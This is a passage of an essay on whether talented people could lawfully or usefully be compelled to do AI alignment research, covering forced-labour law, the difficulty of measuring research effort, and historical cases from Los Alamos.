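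The Forced Labour Convention (1930) of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, defines forced labour as work that someone has not offered to do voluntarily and does under threat of a penalty. It makes exceptions for military work by conscripts, normal civic duties, some prison labour, minor community services and emergencies such as wars, floods and epidemics. Work at a civilian alignment institute would not count as military work. The organisation's experts understand an emergency as a sudden event that calls for an immediate response, a description that poorly fits a danger people have debated for decades. A 1957 convention also forbids governments from using forced labour for economic development or as a punishment for political views.

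Article 12 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives Germans the right to choose their occupation, place of work and place of training. The state may require particular work only from prisoners under a court sentence or as part of a traditional public duty that applies to everyone equally, such as helping to fight fires. Article 12a separately lets the state conscript men and, if the country is under attack, require some civilian work. A law that sent gifted mathematicians to a research institute in peacetime would fit none of these exceptions.

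The US Thirteenth Amendment (1865) bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and it applies to private employers as well as the government. But the Supreme Court has allowed some compulsory public duties. It upheld a Florida law that made men work on the roads six days a year in 1916, and the military draft in 1918. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), it struck down a law that in effect made it a crime to leave a job while owing the employer an advance on wages. A funder can sue a graduate for the money due under a service bond, but a state cannot imprison her merely for leaving the job.

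Courts have occasionally allowed more pressure on professionals. In the 1950s Norway required new dentists to work for up to two years in places that lacked them. The state sent a dentist named Iversen to the far north, and a court fined him when he left early. He complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which rejected the case in 1963. Several members stressed that the service was short, well paid and within his own profession. If the state made a composer become an alignment researcher, the work might be well paid, but it would not be short or within the composer's own profession.

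### Effort that nobody can measure

Even if compulsion were lawful, it might not produce any useful ideas. *Crooked Timber's Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (late entrant)* (2009) points out that when others see only what workers produce, talented ones can match an ordinary colleague's output and slack off for the rest of the day. Economists have designed incentives to make such people reveal their ability, but these still rely on measurable output.

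In alignment research, hard work and idleness can look much the same. Suppose a committed researcher has a 10% chance of an important result each year, and one who only pretends to work has a 1% chance. If an official initially thinks a drafted researcher is equally likely to be either, three years without an important result should raise the official's estimate that the researcher is pretending only from 50% to 57%. Punishing everyone with such a record would mean punishing nearly three-quarters of the committed researchers. They would soon learn to choose small, safe problems that produced something every year.

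Gifted teenagers could avoid the draft by deliberately doing badly in mathematics, as Cohen feared. A polygenic score would not show whether they were pretending, because a child with a high score may really be bad at the subject.

Conscripts sometimes work hard on scientific problems. The physicist Richard Feynman described technically trained soldiers whom the US Army sent to Los Alamos, where scientists were building the atomic bomb. The soldiers did calculations on punched-card machines, and at first nobody told them why. They finished three problems in nine months. Once Feynman had permission to explain the project, they worked at night, invented better methods and finished nine problems in three months. The story suggests that a sense of purpose can matter a lot even when people cannot leave. But those soldiers had a clear task, and Feynman could count the problems they solved.

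### Independent judgement

Supporters hope that enhanced people will notice mistakes that today's researchers miss. To do that, they would need to think differently from the people who steer them. Suppose each of 20 researchers has a 5% chance of finding a fatal flaw in a popular safety method. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 64%. If they have all learned the same assumptions so thoroughly that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 5%. Most real groups would fall in between, but a programme that rewarded agreement would move them towards the lower figure.

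Researchers also need to be free to leave if they conclude that they are in the wrong job. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build the weapon first. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned the attempt, he left Los Alamos, which a drafted scientist could not have done. He later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons.

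Benson-Tilsen's move from alignment research to human genetics is another example. An official with a fixed list of safety jobs would have counted it as a loss to the field. Whether or not he was right, he could test his new idea only because nobody made him stay in alignment research.

Writing as TsviBT, he told effective altruists that reducing existential risk was his main reason for promoting the technology, though he would also support it if AI posed no danger. He asked whether someone with such a motive might be "doing bad things in bad ways for supposedly good reasons". He answered that if the technology benefits individuals and society, people can develop it ethically at every stage and defend it in public.

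Funders and recruiters could be equally open. If a foundation offers couples free embryo screening because it wants more safety researchers, it should tell them so before they accept. A recruiter can tell a young mathematician who funds the programme, what the funders want from her and why other experts disagree with them. She could then look for flaws in the funders' reasoning, which is partly what they want her to do, and she may decide to do something else, such as write music.
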